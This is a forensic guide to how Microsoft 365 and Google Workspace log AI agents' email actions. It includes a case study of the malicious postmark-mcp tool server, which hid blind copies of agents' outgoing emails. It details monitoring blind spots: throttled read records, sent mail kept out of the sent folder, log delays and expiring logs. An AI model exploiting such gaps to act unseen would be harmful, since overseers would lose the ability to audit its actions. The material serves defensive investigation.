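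Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, gives each agent its own identity, which an organisation creates from a template called a blueprint. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026), the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions, so anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to use every agent made from it. Graeber's agent was called Agent001.

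| Time (UTC) | What happened | Where Microsoft recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 15:06:23 | Matt consented to the blueprint's `access_agent` scope | Entra audit log |
| 15:26:45 | Agent001 obtained an access token on Matt's behalf | Sign-in log |
| 15:27:05 | Agent001 sent the email | Graph activity log and Purview audit log |

The consent entry lists the blueprint rather than Agent001, but an investigator can connect it to the email through the blueprint's identifier, which also appears in the Purview and sign-in entries. The consent type is "AllPrincipals", Microsoft's term for a grant that covers every user in the organisation, although Graeber describes only his own consent. He could grant this because he was a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, as the role codes in the Graph entry show. Investigators of a real incident should check the consent type, because the grant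 may cover far more users than the one who complained.

### How the entries join

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, has an audit log that covers most of Microsoft 365, including the email service, Exchange. Graph, the API that programs use to access Microsoft 365 data, has its own activity log. Two identifiers link these logs to the sign-in log, though their field names sometimes differ between logs.

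| Log | Request identifier | Token identifier | What the entry adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purview (Exchange entry) | `ClientRequestId` | `AppAccessContext.UniqueTokenId` | Agent, user, recipient, subject |
| Graph activity | `ClientRequestId` | `SignInActivityId` | True network address, scopes, exact API call |
| Sign-in | None | `UniqueTokenIdentifier` | Agent's name, type of access |

The Purview entry describes the email itself. It records the agent's identifier, the user, the recipient, the subject, the time and the size of the message (2,790 bytes), but not the text. Its sign-in type is "owner", as if Matt had sent the email himself. South's complaint that services often log an agent's calls as the user's own would apply here too, except that Microsoft now adds a separate field with the agent's identifier. A search that filters only by user or sign-in type would still mix the agent's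 emails with Matt's.

The Graph entry shows that Agent001 called the `sendMail` function for Matt's mailbox and that Graph accepted the request, returning code 202. The entry doesn't include the recipient or subject because this log stores the URL of each API call, not its contents. It does list the token's scopes, which allowed Agent001 to read and change all of Matt's mail, send messages, and change his mailbox settings, including by creating forwarding rules. An investigator looking into one email therefore also has to check whether Agent001 used its access in any of these other ways.

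The sign-in entry gives the name Agent001, while the Purview entry has only a string of letters and digits. The sign-in entry also shows the type of token, which affects how quickly Microsoft can cut off the agent's access.

The token identifier links everything an agent did with one token, which might be hundreds of emails, and the request identifier picks out a single call. According to Microsoft's documentation, the calling program can choose whether to send a request identifier, and Graph generates one if it doesn't. A badly written agent could presumably send the same value every time, so it is safer to match on both identifiers. The Graph log's `UniqueTokenId` field is blank in all of Graeber's examples, though it looks like the right one to use.

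### Matching by time instead

In Graeber's first scenario, Agent001 adds a new password to a blueprint. The resulting entry in the Entra audit log has no identifier linking it directly to the Graph log, so Graeber found a matching Graph request by looking for the same agent doing the same kind of action at about the same time. He warned that such inference is always prone to error. The entry also labels the agent "notAgentic", which Graeber attributed to the product still being in public preview.

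The pair he published doesn't seem to match. The audit entry records a password being added to the "Prod" blueprint, but the Graph request, 59 seconds earlier, was for the "Dev" one. He may have pasted the wrong entry, or the agent may have made two requests a minute apart and he found the wrong one. A shared request identifier would have exposed the mismatch. This was a test with one agent in an almost empty organisation. An investigator matching entries by time in a busy organisation would have many more candidates to confuse.

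The times in the email case can also be misleading. The token's recorded issue time is 15:21:45, exactly five minutes before the sign-in that produced it. The other two scenarios have the same gap, to within a second, so Microsoft probably backdates tokens to allow for computers whose clocks disagree. The sign-in entry has one timestamp for the sign-in (15:26:45) and another for the entry itself (15:28:55). A timeline sorted by entry time would put the sign-in after the email that depended on it. The duration in the Graph entry would be 77 minutes if it were in milliseconds, as Microsoft's documentation specifies, but Exchange completed the request within about a second, so the figure is presumably in a smaller unit.

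### The network address in the Purview entry is Microsoft's

The Purview entry lists the email's source as 40.126.23.26, a Microsoft network address. Agent001 had called Graph, which passed the request to Exchange, and Exchange apparently logged the address of the server that sent it the request. The Graph and sign-in entries both give the address Agent001 actually used, 51.3.97.221.

An investigator with only the Purview entry might conclude that the email came from one of Microsoft's own services, or that Matt had sent it from webmail. Searching other logs for the Microsoft address would turn up unrelated traffic, and blocking that address could interrupt legitimate programs without stopping the agent. Purview also shows a Microsoft address for the Teams message in Graeber's series. In an earlier post, Red Canary found that read entries containing the client application's identifier always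 had a Microsoft network address, wherever the program was running.

The true address identifies only the last machine the connection passed through before reaching Microsoft, which may not be where the person was sitting. The sign-in log places it in Ashburn, Virginia, a town full of data centres, so it could belong to a rented server or a VPN. The consent entry has yet another address, 20.106.103.146, next to the name of a Microsoft service, and that is probably not Matt's either.

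### A sent email that is not in the sent folder

The last field in the Purview entry is `SaveToSentItems`, and its value is "false". A program that sends mail through Graph can stop Exchange from saving a copy in the sent folder, and Graeber's program did. Matt would have found no trace of the invoice email in his sent folder that afternoon, and only the recipient would have had a complete copy.

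The AI Village's operators could check their agents' approval requests against the sent folder, but in Graeber's case they would have seen nothing wrong. An agent asked to list the emails it has sent might also look in the sent folder and give an honest but incomplete answer.

People who investigate mailbox fraud already distrust the sent folder. Practical 365's *Mailbox Breaches* begins with an accounts department whose clients are receiving emails with new bank details that don't appear in its shared sent folder. The intruder had deleted the copies, and the article recommends searching the Graph log for deletion requests. That search would miss Graeber's email, because there was never a copy to delete. It is better to search for the sending itself, using either `sendMail` calls in the Graph log or "Send" events in Purview.

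A program that sends thousands of automatic notices may have good reason to keep them out of someone's sent folder, so the setting is not evidence of bad intent. Because the Purview entry includes the setting, an administrator can list every email that an agent sent without keeping a copy and ask the people responsible to explain why. The entry also contains the message identifier that mail servers use, which the administrator can use to find the email in Exchange's delivery records. None of these logs keeps the email's text, so an organisation that needs it has to get it from the agent trace, a separate mail archive or the recipient.

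### Telling three kinds of agent sign-in apart

Agent001 could have sent the email under its own identity, through a user account of its own, or on Matt's behalf. Which method it used determines whom to question and what to revoke, but Graeber found no field in Microsoft's logs that directly identifies the method. He tested all three and compared the results.

| Type of access | Sign-in log table | `agentType` | `agentSubjectType` |
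|---|---|---|---|
| App-only | `AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs` | `agenticAppInstance` | `notAgentic` |
| Agent's own user account | `AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs` | `agenticAppInstance` | `agentIDuser` |
| On-behalf-of | `AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs` | `agenticAppInstance` | `notAgentic` |

The value "notAgentic" is easy to misread. In Matt's case it means that the subject, the person whose access the agent was using, is not an agent. The app-only sign-in has the same value, so an investigator also needs to know which table the entry came from. An agent's own user account has no password and never signs in interactively, so an administrator who looks only at the interactive sign-in log will miss that account's sign-ins and any on-behalf-of access.

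These rules come from one person's tests in one organisation in May 2026, on a product that Microsoft was still changing. Compass Security describes the same three ways of signing in and modified a testing tool to perform them. An administrator could repeat the tests with a harmless agent before relying on the table, and doing so should take an afternoon.

### What the agent read

Agent001 had permission to read all of Matt's mail, but the entries about the invoice email don't show whether it did. To find out, an investigator needs MailItemsAccessed, the event Purview logs when mail is read. Microsoft's documentation divides these events into two kinds. "Bind" access means a program opened an individual message, and the log lists that message's identifier. "Sync" access means desktop Outlook copied a folder to someone's computer. The log then has only one entry for the folder, so the investigator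 has to assume that every message in it was exposed.

An agent that works through Graph should leave bind entries rather than sync entries. Red Canary never found a client application's identifier in a sync entry, though it hadn't confirmed that programs can't synchronise. Bind entries are much more useful than sync entries after a breach, because the organisation can look up each message. In Red Canary's sample, each message also has a client request identifier, so an investigator should be able to match reads to the Graph log in the same way as the test email.

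The entries aren't a count of the agent's actions. Exchange combines all the messages opened within two minutes into one record, and drops repeat reads of the same message within an hour unless something else about the access has changed. An agent that opens one contract ten times in an hour may appear to have opened it once. Exchange also logs the event when a program retrieves a message, even if no person or model processes the text.

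Microsoft advises investigators to separate an intruder's reads from the owner's by network address and mail protocol. The address doesn't help identify an agent's reads, because it belongs to Microsoft, so the application's identifier is more useful. The session identifier can also help, but Red Canary found it missing from almost half the records in its data.

#### The limit on read records

The throttling that leaves some reads unrecorded has applied only to bind access. An older version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* says that once a mailbox generated 1,000 bind records in less than 24 hours, Exchange stopped recording bind access for the next 24. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes ever reached that limit. The current version no longer mentions the limit and doesn't say whether Exchange still applies it. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025),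 a guide by incident responders, describes it as being in force, as does a detection rule that Elastic, a security software company, updated in September 2026.

How badly this affects agents depends on what Exchange counts. Microsoft described a limit of 1,000 audit records. A day has 720 two-minute intervals, so if the grouping works as documented, an agent reading steadily in one session and one folder would produce at most 720 records and would not reach the limit alone. Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Items Accessed Excessively* (2025) instead describes a limit of 1,000 mailbox items. An agent opening a message every two seconds would pass that in 33 minutes, and could then read for a day without leaving a record. Until Microsoft clarifies which it counts, investigators should follow NVISO and look first for entries where `IsThrottled` is true, which mark the start of such a gap.

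#### From a premium extra to a standard log

Until 2024 most organisations couldn't see these events, because Microsoft reserved them for its more expensive licences. Microsoft made them more widely available after a 2023 intrusion in which a group it calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge valid tokens and read email at US government agencies. The State Department detected the intrusion. According to Red Canary, the department paid for the premium log and had used it to list every application that read its mailboxes, with an alert, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual.

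A customer had needed a premium licence to discover a breach that began with Microsoft's own key. Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for administrators, links Microsoft's embarrassment over this to its decision to make the MailItemsAccessed event available with standard licences. The rollout began in May 2024, as Microsoft's arishojaswi announced in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (2024). "Send" became available with standard licences at the same time, so the Purview entry at the centre of Graeber's test would once have required a premium licence too. *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a search for MailItemsAccessed.

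The State Department's method should suit agents well. An organisation can list which agents normally read which mailboxes and get an alert when a new agent appears, even if its token is valid. Some alerts will be false alarms. Red Canary describes legitimate mail programs that cause a large spike in reads when they first start because they copy the whole mailbox. An agent that indexes a user's mail on its first day could do the same.

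### Which logs must be on beforehand

The three logs have different owners inside Microsoft, and it shows in their defaults.

| Log | On by default | Licence | How long Microsoft keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purview audit log | Yes | Office or Microsoft 365 E3 or E5 for default recording of reads | 180 days, or one year for Exchange entries with a premium licence |
| Graph activity log | No | Entra ID P1 or P2, plus an Azure subscription | Not at all, unless the organisation sends it to storage |
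| Sign-in log and Entra audit log | Yes | Any | 7 days with the free edition, 30 days with P1 or P2 |

The Graph log is the one most likely to be missing, because an administrator has to switch it on and choose where to store it. Microsoft keeps no entries from before then. Storing the log also costs money. Microsoft roughly estimates that an organisation of 1,000 users will generate 15 gibibytes a month in its log analysis service, and one with busy agents will probably generate more. Without the Graph log, the sign-in log can still supply the true address for as long as its entries last, but it can't supply the exact API call.

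NVISO has often found Purview's audit log switched off in organisations that called for help, even though Microsoft has supposedly enabled it by default since 2019. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* also reports that Microsoft did not add the "Send" and MailItemsAccessed events to mailboxes whose audit settings an administrator had customised. The quickest way to check for both problems is to have an agent read and send one message, then search for both events the next day. The search should use the unified audit log. Many guides still recommend the older mailbox-only commands, but Microsoft scheduled those for retirement by the end of 2025.

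The Purview search has to wait until the next day because events can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to become searchable, according to Microsoft's 2024 training material. Graph log entries usually arrive within 30 minutes but occasionally take two hours. An alert based on either log cannot fire until the entry arrives, so the delay adds to the exposure window. An agent sending one email a minute could send 30 emails during a 30-minute delay, or 1,440 during Purview's maximum delay of 24 hours.

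Microsoft offers ten-year retention of log entries as an add-on to the premium licence, but neither the add-on nor a licence upgrade restores expired entries. Longer retention also depends on the licence of the user who generated the entry. That works for on-behalf-of access, where the licence of a user such as Matt applies. An app-only agent has no user, so an administrator who needs its records for more than 180 days would do better to export them than to rely on longer retention.

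Since the summer of 2026, Microsoft has also sold monitoring designed to detect risky behaviour by agents across an organisation. According to Microsoft (2026), it requires either the Microsoft 365 E7 or the Agent 365 subscription. Graeber's reconstruction needed neither subscription because it used only logs that someone had set up in advance.

Suppose the recipient of a similar email complains after 45 days, and the organisation has Entra ID P1 but has never exported a log. The email's Purview entry still gives the agent's identifier, the user, the recipient, the subject and a network address, which belongs to Microsoft. If an administrator has since deleted the agent, the identifier may no longer lead to a name. The sign-in and consent entries expired in Entra 15 days earlier, though Purview holds some Entra records that might fill part of the gap. There is no Graph entry because nobody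 switched that log on.

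## What Google Workspace records when an agent uses Gmail

Google Workspace records an agent's work in Gmail in two logs. The Gmail log covers what happened to messages, and the OAuth log covers which programs obtained access and which API calls they made. An administrator can search both in the Admin console, Google's management website, or download them through Google's Reports API. Like other provider logs, neither contains the user's request or the model's reasons.

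Many organisations have had access to the Gmail log for only about a year. Google previously limited it to customers with the security investigation tool, which comes with the more expensive editions, according to *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

### One email in two logs

Suppose Maria connects a third-party agent to her work Gmail account. The agent finds a supplier's message, reads it, drafts and sends a reply, and gets rid of the original. The Reports API names every Gmail event "delivery" and uses a number to show what happened. The numbers below come from Google's *Gmail Activity Events*.

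| Step | Gmail log | OAuth log |
|---|---|---|
| Maria grants access | None | Grant, with the application and scopes |
| Agent searches the mailbox | None listed | API call |
| Agent reads the message | 33: an application accessed a message for a user | API call |
| Agent saves a draft | 29: saved as draft | API call |
| Agent sends the reply | 1: message sent | API call |
| Agent moves the original to Trash | 13: moved to Trash | API call |
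| Agent deletes it permanently | 27: permanently deleted | API call |
| Maria revokes access | None | Revoke |

The Gmail entry for the reply gives the sender, recipient, subject, time and message identifier. For the API call entry, Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* lists the application, the API, the method called and the response size in bytes, but no recipient, message identifier or search terms. The response size can still be useful, because an agent that suddenly receives gigabytes instead of its usual few kilobytes at a time is probably copying the mailbox.

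Unlike Microsoft's, Google's documented fields don't include a request identifier that appears in both logs, so an investigator has to match entries by user, application and time. This is less of a problem because the Gmail entry can identify the application by itself.

Reads are the least certain part of the table. In 2025 Google announced an event for messages opened by Gemini, its own AI. The current description of event 33 covers any application, but Google doesn't state that every read by a third-party agent produces one. An administrator can check by having the agent open a known message. If no event 33 appears, the administrator can tell from the API call that the agent retrieved something, but not which message.

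The Gmail list also has no event for creating a filter, Gmail's version of a mailbox rule. An agent can create one through Google's own tool server, and the API call may be the only record of it in these two logs. Archiving does have an event (26). It would have let an administrator separate the messages Summer Yue's agent archived from those she had archived herself, but these logs are for organisations and hers was a personal account.

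#### Only some editions record API calls

Google's *OAuth log events* lists API call events as available only in Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, and Cloud Identity Premium. A company on a Business edition can see in the OAuth log that Maria authorised an agent to read and send mail, and can find the sent message in the Gmail log, but it can't see the agent's searches in either log.

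### What the agent fields cover

Google has added three fields that describe AI agents.

| Field | Possible values | Logs that list it |
|---|---|---|
| By an agent | True or False | Gmail, OAuth, Workspace Studio |
| Agent info | The agent's ID, name and product | Gmail, OAuth, Workspace Studio |
| User approved | True or blank | OAuth, Workspace Studio |

Workspace Studio is Google's no-code tool for building automations, called flows. "Agent info" supports only flows so far, but Google plans to add other agents. Google also offers "work agents" and Gemini Enterprise agents, which can use the same data.

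Workspace Studio flows could draft emails but not send them until August 2026. When Google added sending, it announced in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) that audit events for sent emails would include the flow's identifier and owner. This applies only to newly created flows, so an email from an older flow may look as if the flow's owner sent it.

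Google's *Gmail log events* adds an exception: Gmail "does not support agent context in Message Delivery events". The page doesn't define those events. Google probably means the ones that mail servers generate as they carry a message, such as its arrival or a bounce. It can't mean everything the Reports API calls "delivery", because that includes every Gmail event and the agent fields would then have no use. If the narrower meaning is right, the send event would still identify the flow, as Google promised in its August announcement. An administrator can check by creating a new flow and having it send a test email.

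If the send event has no agent information, the administrator can use Studio's own log. According to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*, this log records each run of a flow and the start and end of each step, with a flow ID, a run ID and the app involved. The administrator would have to match the step to the email by time.

In the "User approved" field, True means that a user approved the action, but a blank may mean that the user refused, that Google never asked, or that the field doesn't support the agent. An investigator therefore can't rely on a search for blanks to find emails sent against a user's wishes.

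### Identifying a third-party agent

Maria's agent is not a Studio flow, so "False" under "By an agent" is not evidence that she sent the email herself. The Gmail log's application fields are more reliable. They record the application's name, its OAuth client ID, its developer's Google Cloud project, and whether it was impersonating a user. Since March 2026 administrators have been able to filter the Gmail log by application in the investigation tool, and to filter Reports API results by client ID, according to Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026).

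The client ID is the best of these, because two applications can have the same name. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, the setup instructions for its own tool server, tells developers to enter "Gmail MCP Server" as the app name. If three teams follow the instructions, their agents will all have that name but different client IDs.

A client ID identifies the registered program, not a particular agent or conversation. If Maria runs two agents through one client, an auditor can't tell them apart by client ID in the logs, and cancelling her grant to that client cuts off both. An organisation can avoid this by registering a separate client for each agent.

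The impersonation field matters for service accounts with domain-wide delegation, which an administrator can grant to let a program act as users who never signed in or consented. Another log, described in Google's *Access Evaluation log events*, records the address of the service account that impersonated the user.

An agent that uses a signed-in browser has no client ID of its own. The Gmail log does record a client type, such as Web or Android, and a mail session identifier, which might distinguish the agent's actions from Maria's if they signed in separately.

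#### Google's tool servers may change this

On 24 November 2026, Google made its Workspace tool servers generally available with built-in audit logging (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026) reports that Google's terms will require AI agents to use these servers from 1 February 2027. Smith also reported that the Gmail server couldn't send email without partner access, but Google's configuration page now lists tools for sending, replying to and forwarding email.

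Anyone who connects an agent to the Gmail server through a user's consent must tick a box marking the OAuth client as one for an AI-powered agent, so Google has the information it would need to label third-party agents in its logs. The configuration page mentions "agent attribution" among the administrator's controls, but the log documentation still lists only Studio flows as supported. Until Google reconciles the two pages, administrators should keep a list of their agents' client IDs. Service accounts can't be marked this way, so they would need separate treatment even if Google starts using the mark in its logs.

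The tool server can also request the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending, by having the agent's software display a form and return the answer. If Google extends "User approved" to these agents, a value of True would show only that the software returned an approval. Badly designed or compromised software could presumably return one without showing Maria anything.

### How soon entries appear and how long they last

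Google publishes the expected delay and retention period for each log.

| Log | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| OAuth | Up to a few hours | 6 months |
| Access Evaluation | A couple of minutes | Generally 6 months |
| Workspace Studio | A couple of minutes | 6 months |

Email log search, a separate tool for basic questions about whether a message arrived, goes back only 30 days.

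The Access Evaluation log partly makes up for the OAuth log's delay by recording within minutes that an access token was issued, along with the client ID and, for non-Google applications, the scopes. But after logging an event, it omits repeats with the same details for 24 hours. An agent that renews its token every hour may therefore appear only once a day, so an investigator should search the whole previous day rather than just the minutes before the incident.

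Administrators can't delete log data or change how long Google keeps it. This protects the record from a dishonest administrator or a thief who has taken over an administrator's account. However, Google warns of a small chance that events will arrive later than the stated times, and in rare cases it may not report an event at all. So if Maria's supplier has an email that is missing from the log, that doesn't prove the email is a forgery.

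Deleted messages may also be missing from searches of the Gmail log. According to Google's instructions for that log, administrators can search only for data in messages "that have not yet been deleted from Trash". The same sentence appears in the instructions for the OAuth log, which doesn't record messages, so it may be standard text that Google copied between pages. If the limit does apply to the Gmail log, an agent with permission to delete mail permanently could send an email, then delete the sent copy to make the event harder to find. Investigators can guard against this by exporting the relevant entries early.

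### An unwanted email at 10:00

At 10:00 Maria's agent sends a supplier an email she didn't want. Her employer has Enterprise Standard, which includes API call events. The table is based on Google's usual delays.

| When the administrator looks | Without exported logs | With exported logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The email's recipient, subject and time, and the client ID that sent it. Probably the agent's scopes. | Possibly nothing more, since exports can take 10 minutes |
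| 14:00 | Probably also the API calls, including searches and calls to other users' mailboxes | The same entries, in a database that can combine them with other records |
| Seven months later | Nothing from either log | Everything the export saved from both logs, if the organisation kept it that long |

By 10:05 the administrator knows which client's access to revoke and doesn't need to wait for the OAuth log. An administrator with the right privileges and edition can also read the email itself through the investigation tool, which Microsoft's log entry for Graeber's test email would not have allowed. Finding out what else the agent did may take longer. At 10:05 the Gmail log should show other messages the agent sent or deleted, but its searches and any new filters may not appear until the afternoon.

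If the agent also searched Maria's mailbox for passwords at 10:00, an alert on API calls might not trigger until the afternoon, while an alert on sent mail could trigger within minutes.

With a Business edition, the 14:00 search would add no API calls. The administrator could still find the grant, but only if Maria approved the agent within the past six months. If she approved it in March and it sent the email in October, the log entry for her approval would have expired, even though the approval still worked.

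After seven months without an export, the administrator has to rely on whatever other parties kept. The supplier or Maria's sent folder may have a copy of the email, and the agent's software may have a trace. The copies could show what the email said, but might not show whether Maria or the agent sent it.

#### Keeping logs for longer than Google does

Organisations with some editions, including Enterprise Standard, can send both logs continuously to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google's *Set up service log exports to BigQuery* states that the export includes the previous 180 days of activity. An organisation that turns on the export a month after an incident should therefore still get the relevant entries, unlike with Microsoft's Graph log.

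According to the same instructions, BigQuery deletes exported data after 60 days by default, which is sooner than Google deletes the original. But elsewhere on the page, Google says the tables aren't deleted automatically, so an administrator should check the expiry date on the actual tables. Log events also won't be exported unless the project has billing enabled.

The list of logs that BigQuery accepts includes Gmail and OAuth but not Access Evaluation or Workspace Studio. An organisation can collect those two through the Reports API. Organisations without the BigQuery export can use the same API for the Gmail log. Each Gmail request can cover at most 30 days, according to Google's *Admin SDK API . activities*, so retrieving six months of logs takes several requests.

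A manual download from the console is enough for a small incident. Each download is limited to 100,000 rows as standard, or 30 million with the investigation tool. An agent that generated one entry every two seconds would reach the 100,000-row limit in about 56 hours.

Administrators can't alter Google's copy of the logs, but anyone with editing rights to the BigQuery project can change or delete the exported tables. Neither the agent nor the people who run it should have those rights.

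## The postmark-mcp package that copied outgoing emails to a stranger

Microsoft's and Google's logs record the request that reached the email service, but a tool server can change a request before it arrives. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that this was happening in an unofficial tool server for Postmark, a service businesses use to send email from their own software. When an agent sent a message through the tool server, Postmark also delivered a hidden copy to an address at giftshop.club, a domain that Koi thought might be another of the developer's projects.

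The developer distributed the tool server as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark had a genuine tool server with the same name, but only on GitHub. Postmark said in a statement that it had no involvement with the npm package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the developer had copied the official code. The copy still listed Jabal Torres as its author. Torres writes about the official server on Postmark's blog, so his name was presumably copied with the code, which is why an author's name inside a package is poor evidence of who published it.

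### Ten days on npm

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | An account called "phanpak" publishes version 1.0.0 |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 adds the hidden recipient. The last version, 1.0.18, appears the same day |
| 25 September | Koi publishes its report. The package is no longer on npm |
| 26 September | A public database of software flaws lists the package as malicious from 1.0.16 |

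The dates come from The Hacker News (2025), Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), Semgrep, and OSV's database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

The package's first 15 versions all came out within about two days, which is not long to build trust. Yet Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions", and Koi describes a tool that worked flawlessly through those versions and became part of developers' daily routine before it began copying their emails. An organisation that refused packages less than a month old would never have installed this one.

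### How many people it affected

The Hacker News gives the only published count, 1,643 total downloads. Koi gives 1,500 downloads "every single week", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* and the academic paper *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) both repeat that figure. The package existed for less than two weeks, which is hardly long enough to show a weekly pattern.

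Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this guesswork and offers no data for either assumption.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package, especially a new one. npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explains that the count includes downloads by build servers, robots that download every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are sites that keep their own copy of the registry. Mirrors usually fetch each new version the day it appears. If the developer used every version number up to 1.0.18, there were 19 versions, and 50 mirrors and robots fetching each one would account for 950 downloads with no users.

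The deletion is another reason to doubt the weekly figure. Koi says it contacted the developer, who then deleted the package. npm's published rules let an owner delete a package more than 72 hours old only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If he deleted it shortly before Koi's report, more than 1,300 of the 1,643 downloads must have come in the first few days, when he was publishing one version after another. That looks more like automated copying than a growing number of users.

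Dave Ferguson of the security company ReversingLabs suggested that the attack may have been just a test, because the genuine project on GitHub had only two stars. The number of organisations affected is unknown but probably well below 300, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark don't name any. Postmark delivered the hidden copies, so it could presumably have found the affected customers by searching its records for the address, but its statement doesn't include a number.

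The package also copied fewer emails than Koi's phrase "every email" suggests. In the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published, the tool for ordinary emails added the hidden recipient, but the tool for emails based on a template did not. Emails that a company's other software sent straight to Postmark never passed through the package. Koi lists password resets and invoices among the stolen material, but companies often send those from a template or directly from their own software, so the stranger may have received fewer of them than the list suggests.

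### One email, five records

Suppose Maria's agent uses the package to send a contract to a supplier.

| Record | Recipients it shows |
|---|---|
| Agent trace, the agent's request | The supplier |
| Agent trace, the tool server's reply | The supplier |
| The tool server's own log | The supplier |
| Postmark's provider log | The supplier, and the stranger as a blind copy |
| The email the supplier receives | The supplier |

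The tool server received a request with one recipient and built a message with two. Its log entry and its reply to the agent both listed only the recipient from the request. The reply also included a success message and the MessageID, Postmark's identifier for the email. Maria's agent trace would therefore accurately record the request and the reply but show no sign of the theft.

The supplier couldn't have noticed either, because mail software normally leaves blind-copy recipients out of the message it delivers. *Bcc Recipients*, a section of a Microsoft technical specification, forbids programs from including them in outgoing mail, except in meeting and task messages.

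Postmark's log includes the stranger's address. According to Postmark's *Messages API*, each message's entry lists the main, copy and blind-copy recipients separately, along with the subject, the text and what happened to the message afterwards. It doesn't show which recipients Maria's agent asked for. Many companies blind-copy their outgoing mail to an archive or a sales database, so an unfamiliar blind-copy address could belong to one of those. Once Koi had published the stranger's address, anyone could search Postmark's log for it. Before then, an auditor needed the agent trace to see that the address didn't belong there.

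### Comparing requested with actual recipients

The check is a subtraction:

unrequested recipients = recipients in the provider log − recipients in the agent's request

For Maria's email, removing the supplier's address from Postmark's list of recipients leaves the stranger's. The MessageID serves as the correlation identifier because it appears in both the agent trace and Postmark's log. A program could take each MessageID from the trace, look up the message at Postmark, put the addresses in the same format and report any recipients missing from the trace. The organisation would have to list the archive addresses it adds on purpose so that the program ignores them. An hourly check would have caught the package within about an hour of its first hidden copy, even if nobody had heard of giftshop.club.

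The audit has to compare recipients. Postmark counts an email to several recipients as one message, so if an agent made 200 requests, the log would contain 200 messages, and the totals would match.

The package's sending tools had no field for copy recipients, so the agent could not have requested a blind copy on any message sent through it. An auditor can no longer rule out the agent this way with the official server, because Postmark now says the server can add copy and blind-copy recipients at the agent's request.

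A more careful thief could avoid the check by having the tool server send the stranger a separate message and return only the MessageID of the real one. To catch this, the program should also look for messages in Postmark's log that match no request in the trace. This works best if the agent has its own API key and its own Postmark "server" (Postmark's name for a folder that organises a customer's outgoing email). Otherwise, many of the unmatched messages will be legitimate ones from other software.

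A tool server could also upload the text of an email to a website, leaving nothing unusual in Postmark's log. Other attacks don't involve email at all. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes tool servers posing as cryptocurrency tools that start password-stealing or similar malware on Windows before the agent makes its first tool call. Comparing recipients would not detect either kind of attack. Restricting which sites and files the tool server can reach would help more.

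#### What else Postmark's log can establish

Postmark records delivery separately for each recipient, so a customer can check whether giftshop.club's mail server accepted or rejected a particular copy. The package also left Postmark's open tracking on, so Postmark may have logged the stranger opening some of the emails. Many mail programs block tracking, so an email with no "opened" event may still have been read.

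These records expire after 45 days by default, and customers can choose anything from 7 to 365 days. A customer with the default setting had until about 1 November to look up emails from 17 September. With the seven-day setting, those records expired the day before Koi's report.

### Why deleting the package was not enough

Removing a package from npm prevents new installations but doesn't affect the copies already on people's computers. Koi and Snyk both warned that these copies would keep running, and each would keep adding the hidden recipient as long as its API key worked.

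Koi and Postmark advised users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and replace any passwords or other credentials they had sent by email. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark API key. There is no evidence that the developer took any keys. Semgrep notes that the package stole no secrets, and the code Snyk published sends the key only to Postmark. In the Salesloft Drift theft, by contrast, thieves took tokens held by a vendor.

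Snyk's advice was still right, because the package had the key in its environment and ran with the user's permissions. The key also gives access to Postmark's message records, including the text of each email. Anyone who took the key could have read weeks of past messages, including emails from before the installation and template emails that the package didn't copy.

Replacing the key also works on copies of the package that nobody has found. A contractor, for example, may have installed it on a laptop that the company's administrators don't manage. Once the administrators delete the old key, Postmark should refuse the laptop's requests even if nobody uninstalls the package.

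It is safer to uninstall every known copy of the package first, then generate a new key, give it to the legitimate programs and delete the old one. If an administrator puts the new key in a computer's settings before uninstalling the package, the package will keep working with the new key. Postmark's *How to cycle a Server API Token* tells customers to generate a new key, after which they get the option to delete the old one. The old key works until they delete it. If uninstalling will take days, the administrator should delete the old key immediately, even though other programs using it will stop sending email. Postmark lets customers create several keys for each of its "servers", so an organisation can avoid this choice by giving each agent its own key.

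Some other measures would have done less than they appear to:

- Snyk also recommended blocking giftshop.club on the company's network. But the hidden copies went from Postmark's servers to giftshop.club and never crossed the customer's network. For the same reason, the "email logs" that users had to check were Postmark's, not those of their own mail server.
- Postmark now lets customers restrict API sending to approved network addresses. This would block a thief using a stolen key from elsewhere, but the package ran on the user's own computer, which would normally have an approved address.

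Someone who installed version 1.0.16 on its first day and deleted the key on the day of Koi's report was exposed for about eight days, nearly all of them before the copying was detected. A user who missed the news could have kept sending copies for much longer. Users also had to replace any passwords and cancel any login links in emails the stranger had already received.

### Which version is installed?

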